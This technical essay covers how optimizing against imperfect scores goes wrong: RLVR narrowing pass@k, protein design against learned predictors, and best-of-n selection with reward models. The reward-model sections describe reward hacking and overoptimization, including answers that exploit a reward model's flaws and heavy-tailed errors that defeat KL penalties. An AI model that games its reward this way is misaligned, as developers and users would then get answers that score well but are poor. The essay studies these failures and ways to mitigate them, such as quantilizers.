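Over the last 15 passes, pass@1 barely rose and pass@256 fell by 4.6 points. Over the whole run, the share of training made up of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%. More training on the problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's output on the solutions it already produces most often. They estimate that 97% of the possible improvement in pass@256 comes from problems the model fails in all eight attempts.

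The number of attempts at which the base model overtakes the trained one varies a lot. In one comparison by Gai and colleagues, a model trained with GRPO was 9.5 points ahead of the base model at one attempt and still 0.7 points ahead at 2,048. It was behind at 3,072 attempts, and 3.8 points behind at 8,192.

A short round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning seems to do much less damage than long reinforcement learning runs, which cause the large losses. Gurung and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its correct solutions to hard programming problems, drawing four attempts per problem. On hard problems from two other benchmarks, its pass@64 stayed at 5.2%.

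Some of those runs eventually lose accuracy on single attempts as well. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) observed sudden drops after long periods of improvement, across two model families and five training methods. They define a *strategy* as a group of solutions that training updates strengthen or weaken together. On math problems, these groups roughly matched the methods a person would recognize as different.

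Their explanation combines two theorems. The first is that, under conditions typical of current training, RLVR very likely concentrates almost all probability for a given problem on one strategy. The second is that high accuracy over a varied set of problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies. If training leaves fewer than this minimum, accuracy has to fall.

The harm comes from losing methods that other problems need. The first theorem alone does not predict this harm, since one good method per problem would be enough to solve them all. But Huang and colleagues found that models near collapse could no longer use some strategies even when prompted to. Performance did not drop on GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its having only four possible answers, which violates a condition of their second theorem. Chen and colleagues' 20-pass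 run also leveled off without a sudden drop, so long training risks late collapse but does not always cause it.

### Does training only sharpen the base model?

Yue and colleagues concluded from the falling pass@k that RLVR does not extend a model's reasoning beyond what the base model can already do. In their view, it only makes the model likely to find on its first attempt the solutions that the base model would find given many attempts.

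Chen and colleagues disagree because an average can hide gains. They followed the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. After training, the model could solve some of these, but it could no longer solve a larger number that it had solved before, so the average fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Since every attempt on these problems is wrong, this training works only by making wrong solutions less likely.

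A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. With a success rate of 1 in 500, it would fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time. For some of the newly solved problems, training may therefore have raised a tiny chance of success that the model already had. This fits the reweighting rule, under which selection cannot create a solution that has zero probability. But for a user, a model that goes from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in ten has gained a new ability.

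Pass@k can also overstate the base model's ability, because it counts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models' wrong answers are not uniformly random, but comparisons at thousands of attempts still require checking the reasoning. Chen and colleagues, meanwhile, attribute part of the early gain in pass@1 to models learning to present their answers in the expected form.

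*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) describes a base model that failed 600 programming problems in 200 attempts each. After fine-tuning on more varied solutions of its own, with no verifier or reward, the model solved 244 of them within the same number of attempts. So the base model's pass@200 had understated what it could do, and a method that only shifts probability can still help a model solve many more problems.

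I think "only sharpens" describes some training runs well but is not a general law. The outcome depends on which problems the training uses, how long it lasts and how the solutions are sampled. In expert iteration on formal proofs, for example, pass@64 rose along with pass@1. Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and a few thousand training problems, so they don't establish a limit on what the much larger models of 2026 can learn.

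### Remedies and their results

The simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. Chen and colleagues tested this with a version of RLVR that gives less weight to correct solutions and so relies more on penalizing wrong ones. On MinervaMath, stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 from 77.9% to 79.4%, closer to the base model's 80.9%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%.

They also tried skipping problems the model already solves and concentrating on those it has not yet solved. This was the only method they tested that matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. It too had a somewhat lower pass@1, at 37.1% on OlympiadBench compared with 39.6% for GRPO. The largest gain in pass@256, 10 points on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems out of 30.

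RLVR often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. This is usually the reverse KL divergence, KL(model ‖ base), which penalizes the model only slightly for dropping a solution. The forward version, KL(base ‖ model), has its arguments in the same order as in a maximum-likelihood refit, so it pushes the model to cover everything the base model produces. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average.

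In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the forward and Jensen–Shannon penalties only to problems the base model already solved reliably. They sampled the base model's solutions to these problems before training and used them as reference data throughout. The model trained on the other problems without a penalty. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on database queries from the Bird collection. Spider is a different set of database tasks, and the last column averages pass@k over six math benchmarks.

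| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

The new penalties prevented the loss in math and recovered part of the loss on database queries, without reducing single-attempt accuracy. On Bird, the forward penalty did no better than the reverse one at 16 attempts. Using all the problems for both the penalty and the reward raised pass@16 to 76.6%, above the base model's score, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%.

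Huang and colleagues argue that no fixed penalty of this kind can always prevent collapse, because a large enough difference in reward between strategies outweighs it. Their runs with a reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty collapsed. They instead gave the model four suggested strategies per problem and added a term that slows down whichever strategy is growing fastest. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME with this method, compared with 43.3% with GRPO. Without that term, the suggestions gave no improvement over GRPO.

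In **differential smoothing**, Gai and colleagues add a bonus proportional to −log p(x) to the reward for correct solutions, so less likely ones get a higher reward. At the optimum, this raises the odds between two correct solutions to a power below one. For example, if the bonus is half as strong as the KL penalty, odds of 10 to 1 shrink to about 3 to 1. Among wrong solutions, less likely ones get a lower reward, so the training does not encourage unusual mistakes.

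Across several models and five math benchmarks, differential smoothing beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points with one attempt and by 0.5 to 6.7 points with 64 attempts. In the comparison where GRPO ended 3.8 points below the base model at 8,192 attempts, differential smoothing ended 1.6 points above the base model. A bonus for all unlikely solutions, right or wrong, was less reliable. It raised pass@8 by 3.4% on a number puzzle with about 16 correct solutions per problem, but lowered it by 9.0% on logic puzzles with only one or two.

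**More varied training data.** The largest gains came from changing how the model samples its training solutions. Gurung and colleagues asked a model to propose several approaches to each problem, either as a list or as the branches of a decision tree. The model then wrote a solution for each approach, and they trained it on the solutions without the instruction to use that approach. They tested it on programming problems that the base model had solved in at most 2 of 64 attempts:

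| Solutions used for training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Correct ones from 4 independent samples per problem | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Correct ones from 64 independent samples at high temperature | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Correct ones from 4 approaches in a tree | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| Correct ones from 4 approaches in a list | 1.8% | 17.5% |
| Incorrect ones from 4 approaches in a list | 1.1% | 14.8% |

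Fine-tuning on incorrect solutions with varied approaches worked better than fine-tuning on correct solutions from independent sampling. Correctness still helped when the approaches were equally varied. The advantage of varied approaches lasted through later reinforcement learning, after which the model trained on tree approaches had a pass@64 of 18.0%, compared with 10.9% for the one trained on four independent samples.

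Fithian and colleagues used an even simpler method. They had the model write five solutions in a row, each time showing it the earlier ones and asking for something different, then trained it on all five without checking whether they were correct. On three programming benchmarks, pass@100 rose by 11 to 13 points, while the same training on independent samples changed it by −3.4 to +1.8 points. Pass@1 fell by about 2 points on two of the benchmarks and by 6 on the third. The researchers caution that these results come from a single round and do not show whether the method stays stable when repeated.

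## Designing proteins against a learned predictor

Protein engineers rarely have a scoring method that, like an answer key, stays reliable no matter how many candidates it checks. To learn how brightly a new protein glows or how tightly it binds, they have to make it and measure it. So they measure a few thousand variants and train a neural network to predict the property for any other sequence. A fit-and-resample loop can then search against the predictions with little effort. The prediction is a proxy score for the laboratory measurement, which is the true score.

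Engineers use this setup to search for sequences better than any they have measured, and these are usually unlike the measured ones. The predictor has no data on such sequences, so a high score may be unrelated to how well the protein works.

### Design by adaptive sampling

Brookes and Listgarten (2018), in *Design by adaptive sampling*, set out a loop close to the cross-entropy method for predictors that report their own uncertainty. For each sequence x, such a predictor gives a range of likely values, and from this the loop computes P(S|x), the chance that x has the desired property S. If S means "fluorescence above a threshold", a sequence predicted to lie exactly at the threshold gets 0.5. This chance is the selection weight:

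w(x) = P(S|x)

In each round, the method sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the samples' predicted values, unless that would lower it, and then refits a generative model to the weighted sequences. The generative model in the experiments was a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that turns random numbers into sequences.

The method assumes that the predictions are right on average, wherever the search goes. If so, staying close to the starting data only hinders the search, and the first experiment supported this. Brookes and Listgarten used neural networks with random weights as the functions to maximize over DNA strings of 6 to 13 letters. They started each run from 1,000 strings, none scoring above the 40th percentile. Within 10,000 samples, their loop nearly always found the best string, out of as many as 67 million. Three competing methods that stayed closer to their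 starting data did little or no better than random search.

In that experiment, though, the same function guided the search and graded the result, so the proxy score could not be wrong.

### Keeping the original model in the weight

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, dropped the assumption of a trustworthy predictor. They first fit a generative model p₀ to the sequences that the predictor was trained on. The target of the search is this original model, conditioned on the desired property:

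target(x) = p₀(x)·P(S|x) / P₀(S)

Here P₀(S) is the average of P(S|x) over sequences from the original model. A sequence scores well under this target only if the predictor rates it highly and the original model could plausibly have produced it.

Properties worth designing for are rare under p₀, so the loop samples from its current model q and corrects with the likelihood ratio, as Rubinstein's method did for rare events:

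w(x) = [p₀(x) / q(x)]·P(S|x)

With this weight, q cancels out of the reweighting rule, so the next model is proportional to p₀(x)·P(S|x) no matter how many rounds came before. With the 2018 weight, every round multiplies in another factor of P(S|x), so an error in the predictor compounds.

The difference disappears if the predictor's P(S|x) is always 0 or 1, because multiplying by 0 or 1 repeatedly has the same effect as multiplying once. With a perfect refit, both methods would then have the same target, so the ratio would only correct fitting errors. The protection against over-scored sequences therefore depends on the predictor giving graded probabilities that at least partly reflect where it could be wrong.

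Brookes and colleagues tested the idea on green fluorescent protein. They needed a true score for any sequence a method might propose, so they fitted a separate statistical model to 34,256 measured variants and treated its output as the truth. They then trained three predictors, a single network, an ensemble of five and an ensemble of 20, on 5,000 variants from the dimmest fifth. All three were badly biased on the brighter proteins outside the training set.

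Eight methods were run against each predictor, with at most 10,000 samples or gradient steps per run. Three sampling methods had nothing to keep them close to the original data: the 2018 method, a version of the cross-entropy method, and *reward-weighted regression*, which uses exponential weights. All three reached sequences with high predicted but low true fluorescence, and larger ensembles did not prevent this. Conditioning by adaptive sampling reached the highest true fluorescence, and among its sequences, those predicted to be brighter were brighter on average.

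### One over-scored type under both weightings

To illustrate the two weightings, suppose the original model produces three types of sequence. Ordinary ones make up 89.9%, and the predictor gives each a 5% chance of having the property. Good ones make up 10% and get a 40% chance. The last 0.1% are worthless, but the predictor wrongly gives them an 80% chance. Suppose also that the threshold stays fixed, the samples are unlimited and the refit is exact.

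| Round | Good, 2018 weight | Over-scored, 2018 weight | Good, anchored weight | Over-scored, anchored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 47% | 0.9% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 85% | 3.4% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 91% | 7.3% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 76% | 24% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% | 47% | 0.9% |

Under the 2018 weight, the over-scored type doubles its odds against the good type every round and eventually takes over. The best time to stop is around round three, but the predictions don't show this. In what is called overoptimization, the average predicted chance of success keeps rising, from 42% in round three to 76% in round ten, while the share of good sequences collapses.

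The anchored loop stops changing the shares after one round because every type then has the same weight. By then the over-scored type is 9.3 times as common as in the original model, so its likelihood ratio is about 0.107 and its weight is 0.107 × 0.8, or 0.086. The good type has a ratio of 0.214 and a weight of 0.214 × 0.4, also 0.086. The ordinary type has the same weight.

The same table shows the anchor's drawback. More than half of the anchored model's output is still ordinary, and a user who happened to stop the other loop at round three would have done much better. Raising the threshold would remove the ordinary sequences, but it could also increase the predictor's errors. The anchor limits how much damage a given error can do, but a large enough error can still outweigh it. For example, if at a higher threshold the predictor gives good sequences a 0.2% chance and over-scored ones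 40%, that 200 to 1 ratio outweighs the original odds of 1 to 100, and the over-scored type ends up twice as common as the good one.

### Retraining the predictor where the search has gone

Both methods leave the predictor unchanged. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, retrain it every round without new measurements. Their method, *autofocusing*, weights each measured example x by q(x)/p₀(x), so an example that the current model produces 20 times as often as the original model did counts 20 times as much. The predictor becomes more accurate where the search is now and less accurate in regions the search has left.

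Fannjiang and Listgarten justify the weighted retraining using what they call the oracle gap (an oracle, in this literature, is the predictor). The gap is the average absolute difference between the true and predicted chance of success over the current model's samples. If the gap is 0.05, the true average success rate is within 5 percentage points of the predicted one. Nobody can compute the gap without knowing the true chances of success, but Fannjiang and Listgarten prove that it is at most √(ε/2), where ε is the average KL divergence from the true distribution of measurements to the predicted one. The weighted retraining aims to make that divergence small.

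Their main test used superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. A model fitted to 21,263 known materials supplied the critical temperatures treated as true. They trained the predictors on simulated materials resembling the lower 80% of the data, where the predictors' typical error was about 7 kelvin. Six methods then searched for materials with higher critical temperatures. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on the sampled designs and the median true temperature of the 20% of designs that the predictor rated highest, averaged over ten trials.

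| Method | Error, fixed predictor | Error, autofocused | True median, fixed predictor | True median, autofocused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | 17.2 K | 12.9 K | 51.5 K | 76.4 K |
| Design by adaptive sampling | 29.6 K | 24.5 K | 57.0 K | 78.9 K |
| Reward-weighted regression | 7.4 K | 12.7 K | 43.4 K | 71.4 K |
| Feedback method, which keeps some older samples | 17.5 K | 11.1 K | 49.2 K | 64.2 K |
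| Cross-entropy method | 148.3 K | 29.4 K | 34.5 K | 67.0 K |
| CMA-ES | 27,493 K | 9,500 K | 42.1 K | 50.2 K |

No material in the dataset had a true temperature above about 138 kelvin, so an error of 27,493 kelvin means CMA-ES had found inputs on which the predictor's output was absurd. CMA-ES made the error worse here because it is a very good optimizer.

A small error shows that the predictions are trustworthy, but it is little evidence that the designs are good. The anchor reduced the error as intended, to 17.2 kelvin compared with 29.6 for the 2018 method. But the anchored designs had a median 5.5 kelvin lower, and the predictor could hardly rank them, with a rank correlation of 0.05 between predicted and true temperatures. With a fixed predictor, reward-weighted regression had the smallest error, probably because its weak selection barely left the training data. Autofocusing increased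 the error of reward-weighted regression but still improved its designs by 28 kelvin.

Autofocusing raised the median for all six methods. It also raised the chance that a top-rated design beat the best value in the training data, from 0.11% to 3.78% for the anchored method.

Later results were less favorable. *Design-Bench* (2022) compared the anchored method with and without autofocusing on eight design tasks, using the true score of the best design. The version without autofocusing had the higher average on six. On superconductors, it scored 0.503 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.421 for the autofocused version and 0.400 for the best example in the data. Simple gradient ascent on the predictor, without an anchor, reached 0.518. The best design can be a lucky outlier, so this measure favors riskier searches more than the median does. Even so, neither anchoring nor autofocusing reliably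 improves the best design.

### What the anchor costs

The likelihood ratio is only as accurate as the original model, which is a fitted neural network. As with the 80 biased coins in rare-event estimation, small errors multiply. If the model overrates a certain kind of sequence by 5% at each of 100 positions, it overrates the whole sequence by a factor of 131. Brookes and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found generative models unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, though they saw no sign of this in their own setting. With variational autoencoders, the ratio is also hard to compute, because the probability of a sequence is a sum over all the random numbers that could have produced it. Brookes and colleagues avoid this sum by taking the ratio for a sequence together with the random numbers that did produce it, which leaves the target unchanged.

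A second drawback is that the target strongly disfavors proteins that the original model gives very low probability, even excellent ones of a new kind. When the predictor is right, as in the 2018 experiment with random networks, this penalty has no benefit.

The weights also become less reliable as the search model moves away from the original model. In the anchored refit, a few samples with unusually high p₀(x)/q(x) can dominate the rest. Autofocusing uses the inverse ratio and has the same problem. If the predictor outputs only 1 or 0 and the search model matches the anchored target, Fannjiang and Listgarten's formulas give autofocusing's weights a variance of 1/P₀(S) − 1, and the effective sample size falls from n measured examples to n·P₀(S). With 17,015 examples and a property that the original model produces once in a thousand samples, the predictor would be retrained on the equivalent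 of 17 examples.

Fannjiang and Listgarten reduce this problem by raising each weight to the power 0.2, which turns a weight of 20 into 1.8. This makes retraining more stable but removes much of the correction. They recommend combining autofocusing with the anchored search, because the anchor keeps q close enough to p₀ for the weights to remain usable.

### Checks from outside the predictor

The easiest independent check is a second predictor. *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026) describes a search for nanobodies, small antibody fragments, each built on one of six frameworks. The search repeatedly copied high-scoring candidates and dropped low-scoring ones. It put 53% of its candidates on one framework that the guiding predictor rated highly, but none of those designs passed a second structure predictor's check. Using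 the second predictor to eliminate frameworks between rounds reduced the problem. A design that satisfies both predictors may still not bind, since both scores come from computer models.

Some scoring flaws are obvious enough to address with a simple rule. In *RosettaSearch* (2026), a language model proposed protein sequences to maximize scores such as a structure predictor's confidence. As the model optimized these scores, they stopped reflecting the quality of the designs. When the prompt included the natural protein, the model sometimes returned it unchanged. The remedy was written feedback, such as a warning when more than 5% of a sequence's six-letter stretches were repeats.

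In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) studied GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds antibodies. They trained 100 networks, differing only in their random starting weights, on variants with one or two mutations. The networks made similar predictions near the training data, but further out their predictions diverged and became implausibly extreme.

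They then designed variants with 5 to 50 mutations and tested thousands of them in yeast. At 5 and 10 mutations, nearly all the designs from the two simplest kinds of predictor bound more strongly than the natural protein. Beyond 10 mutations, success fell sharply. In a closer test of ten binding designs, all five with 5 to 10 mutations bound more strongly than the natural protein, and all five with 20 mutations bound more weakly. Single convolutional networks did worse than the simple predictors, but the median prediction of all 100 networks, or a cautious low estimate from them, did about as well. Fahlberg and colleagues searched by simulated annealing, without refitting a generative model, so their results measure how far from the natural protein the predictors remain useful. A fit-and-resample loop would face the same limit.

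Better coverage in the training data can extend that reach. *Systematic multi-trait AAV capsid engineering for efficient gene delivery* describes six predictors used to design virus shells for gene therapy. Their training library was an even sample of the shells that can be manufactured, rather than a cluster around known good ones. Of the variants designed with these predictors, 88% met all six criteria in laboratory tests.

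The more recent *ProteinGuide* (Xiong, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) has the same conditional target but doesn't refit the generative model. It adjusts a pretrained model's probabilities as the model builds each sequence, according to how much each amino acid raises the predicted chance of success. Fitting errors therefore can't compound from one refit to the next, but errors in the predictor still matter.

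Xiong and colleagues tested guidance on a base editor, an enzyme that changes single letters of DNA. They first measured 2,000 variants from two unguided models, trained a classifier on the results, and then made 2,000 guided designs. The average activity score, a log enrichment under selection, rose from −0.28 to 0.66. The best design fell between two earlier editors that had taken seven and eight rounds of directed evolution, in which researchers mutate a protein, measure the variants and repeat with the best. Xiong and colleagues count their work as a single round, though they also had to measure the first 2,000 variants. The experiment didn't include a refitted model, so it doesn't show that guidance beats refitting in the laboratory.

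Xiong and colleagues did compare guidance with fine-tuning in simulation, on the design of a protein that should bind lead but not zinc. With guidance, 75% of the designs fell in a target region beyond the best measured variants. A model fine-tuned on those variants produced designs that stayed close to them and varied little. Xiong and colleagues expect guidance to perform poorly too when the target lies far outside what the pretrained model produces, and suggest combining it with retraining in that case.

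The most direct remedy is to measure candidates during the search. In *Oracle-Budgeted Protein Design with Stochastic Search and Iterative Imitation*, Khanna-Reiter and Grimm (2026) run ten rounds with 128 new measurements each. They use the predictor only to select which candidates to measure. They then train the generative model on the candidates that measured best and the predictor on all the results, so an over-scored sequence wastes a measurement but is unlikely to become a training example for the generative model. Each round restarts from the best sequence so far and allows at most three mutations, which keeps candidates close to the predictor's training data.

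So far the evidence comes from simulated measurements on eight design problems. The method's average was better than its competitors' on all eight, and its gains in the best sequence were statistically significant on two. Most of the performance came from a sampling scheme that never draws the same series of mutations twice. Refitting the generative model to the best candidates helped on only some problems.

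## Picking the best of n answers with a reward model

Chatbot developers face much the same problem as protein designers. An answer's true score is what people would think of it after reading it carefully, which is expensive to find out. So developers select answers with a reward model trained on a limited number of human comparisons. The simplest way to use one is best-of-n, which keeps whichever of n answers the reward model scores highest. Because it selects only once, it shows the effect of a flawed score before errors compound over repeated rounds.

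### How far best-of-n moves the model

Best-of-n gives an answer at score quantile U the weight n·U^(n−1). The KL divergence from the original model is the average of log(n·U^(n−1)) over the selected answers. Among those answers log U averages −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

This is exact when scores never tie and an upper limit otherwise. For comparison, keeping the top fraction q moves the model by log(1/q), so each value of n has an equivalent top fraction:

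| n | KL divergence | Top fraction with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.0045% |

### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score changes with this distance. Human judgments of so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers from a GPT-3 model, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they selected answers with the proxies and graded them with the gold model.

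The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

gold gain = d·(α − β·d)

where α is the initial slope and β the strength of the decline. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), reaches α²/(4β) there, and is back to zero at twice that distance. They chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

With larger proxies, β fell smoothly, and the peak was higher and came at a larger KL. In the formula, if β halves while α stays the same, the peak gain doubles and the KL at the peak quadruples. For example, a peak at a KL of 3, or about 54 samples, would move to a KL of 12, or about 440,000 samples.

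More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though α and β followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same ones changed nothing. A larger chatbot model gained less from selection because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

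Gao and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning, which used far more KL for the same gain. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. KL is therefore a poor way to compare the strength of selection between methods. Their setup can't detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies, or cases where the gold model departs from what people want.

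### What later measurements added

The decline can also happen without a separate reward model. Some methods train a chatbot directly on human comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning version of the formula, d·(α − β·log d), also fits their results well when GPT-4 is the judge. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

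Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, determined how the gain depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to determine. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. As the number of comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000, the gold gain at the best n grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, but statistical tests on the two larger proxies favored √(log M).

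They derived this form from a simple model in which true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a share p of all possible answers relevant. With a KL budget of K, no method can gain more than

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Selecting beyond a KL of about log(pM) therefore adds risk without any gain. Since best-of-n has a KL of about log n − 1, n should grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. This is only a guide to growth rates, because the theoretical model treats every answer outside the comparisons as unknown, while a real reward model generalizes to new answers.

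Developers can choose the best n for a particular reward model by testing different values against a sample of true scores. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that this search is easy because, as n grows, the true score either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They claim this for any bounded true score, but it is false for some. Suppose an answer is good if the reward model's score for it lies between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-n picks a good answer is then 49% at n = 1, 93% at n = 6, 6% at n = 500 and 95% at n = 30,000. The claim holds if the average true score changes direction at most once as the reward model's score rises, as it would if the reward model were wrong only about the answers it scores highest.

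Their calibration method also covers *soft best-of-n*, which picks one of the n answers, each with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is its proxy score. At the best λ, the true score and the proxy rank have zero covariance among the picks. This matches the covariance rule, since more selection would then leave the average true score unchanged.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the proxy for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. Once n reached about 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. When a proxy disagreed with the true score throughout, the best setting was no selection.

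### Why the tail of the error matters

Suppose the proxy score is R = V + X, where the true score V and the error X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Because V and X have the same distribution, on average half of any proxy score is true score and half is error. Selection of any strength therefore raises the true score by half as much as the proxy score. Best-of-64 raises the proxy score by 3.3 and the true score by 1.7, and best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.6 and 2.3. For unequal variances, Gao and colleagues show that the gain in true score is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) of the proxy gain. If this were the only kind of error, the gold score would never have fallen.

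Errors with a heavier tail behave differently. Suppose half the answers are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = −1). The table compares a normal error of variance 1 with a heavier-tailed error that is always at least 1 and exceeds any x > 1 with probability 1/x².

| Share of answers kept | Good answers among them, normal error | Good answers among them, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 89% |
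| 10% | 99% | 76% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 60% |
| 0.01% | over 99.9% | 51% |

To pass a cutoff t, a good answer needs an error above t − 1 and a bad one needs an error above t + 1. With normal errors, a bad answer becomes far less likely to pass than a good one as t rises. With the heavy tail, the bad answer's chance of passing divided by the good one's is ((t − 1)/(t + 1))², which approaches 1, so a high cutoff selects for large errors and almost ignores quality. This problem can't be seen from the proxy score, which averages about 200 among the top 0.01%.

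If V is normal with variance 1, there is a formula for the gain with any independent error that has a density:

average V above the cutoff t = (density of R at t) / (chance that R exceeds t)

The right-hand side is the rate at which the pool of remaining answers shrinks as the cutoff rises. With normal errors, this rate grows without limit, and so does the true score. With exponential errors of mean 1, the rate levels off at 1, and with errors that have a tail like 1/x², it falls back to zero.

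Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general result. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Their theorem on selection above a cutoff has four assumptions:

- The error and the true score are independent.
- The true score has a finite mean.
- The error is *subexponential*, which means that for large x, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as a single error is.
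- The chance that the true score exceeds t, multiplied by t^p for some p above 1, becomes negligible next to the chance that the error does.

As the cutoff rises without limit, the average true score of the selected answers then returns to what it would be without selection. They also proved that, conversely, the average rises without limit if the true score has no upper limit and the errors are independent with very light tails, such as normal errors.

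A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when proxy scores have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues showed that some models can then reach any average proxy score with a KL divergence from the original model as close to zero as you like. For example, suppose an error gives a proxy score of 10,000 to an answer that the original model produces once in a billion times. Producing it once in a thousand times raises the average proxy score by 10 but the KL divergence by only 0.013, about a fiftieth of the KL divergence for best-of-4.

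Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such tails, using two open models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot looked approximately normal. So did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's texts. The chatbot was so unlikely to produce this string that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the chatbot, while raising the average score by about 0.02.

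This is modest evidence for light tails, because samples of this size provide little information about answers rarer than one in 30,000, and the tests measured proxy scores rather than errors.

Light tails also don't explain why the gold score fell. If error is independent of true score, selection can't make answers worse on average, whatever the errors' tail, because a higher true score always helps an answer pass the cutoff. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true score depend on each other, so that the answers with the largest errors tend to be bad.

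When the reward model's error depends on the true score, a small bounded error can do more harm than a heavy-tailed one. Suppose the true score and the error are again normal with equal variance, except that one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw that lifts its reward-model score just above all the others, while its true score is −2. Best-of-4 raises the average true score by 0.72 and best-of-64 by 1.43, but best-of-1,000 lowers it by 0.42 because it picks an exploit 63% of the time.

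### Quantilizers and what repetition does to their bound

Designers can limit the harm from a flawed score without knowing what the flaw is. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution instead of taking the single best option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a safer alternative to maximizing a utility function that leaves out things its operators care about. For example, a program told to make money on stocks might cause a market crash.

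The guarantee takes one line to prove. No output has a selection weight above 1/q, so for any cost c(x) that is never negative,

average cost after selection = Σ p(x)·w(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/q)·(average cost before selection)

At q = 10%, the expected harm of any kind can increase at most tenfold, even if nobody has thought of that kind of harm. The same argument limits the increase for best-of-n to a factor of n, because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely. Under the same tenfold limit, the quantilizer picks higher-scoring answers on average. Its picks from the top 10% average the 95th percentile, compared with about the 91st for best-of-10.

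The bound weakens quickly when a loop repeats the selection. After T rounds of ideal refitting to the top q, only the top q^T of the original distribution is left, and each remaining output is 1/q^T times as likely as it was originally. This is equivalent to a single quantilizer with fraction q^T, so the bound becomes 1/q^T. At q = 10%, the bound is 10 after one round and 1,000 after three. A disastrous answer that the original model gives once in 100,000 times can therefore reach at most one in 10,000 after one round and one in 100 after three. It reaches the three-round maximum if all such answers score in the top 0.1%.

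The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it offers little protection if the base model often does harm. The post *when to use quantilization* describes a suitable case, in which the base distribution comes from a teacher's behavior. The teacher may forget some possible failures when writing the reward function, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make.

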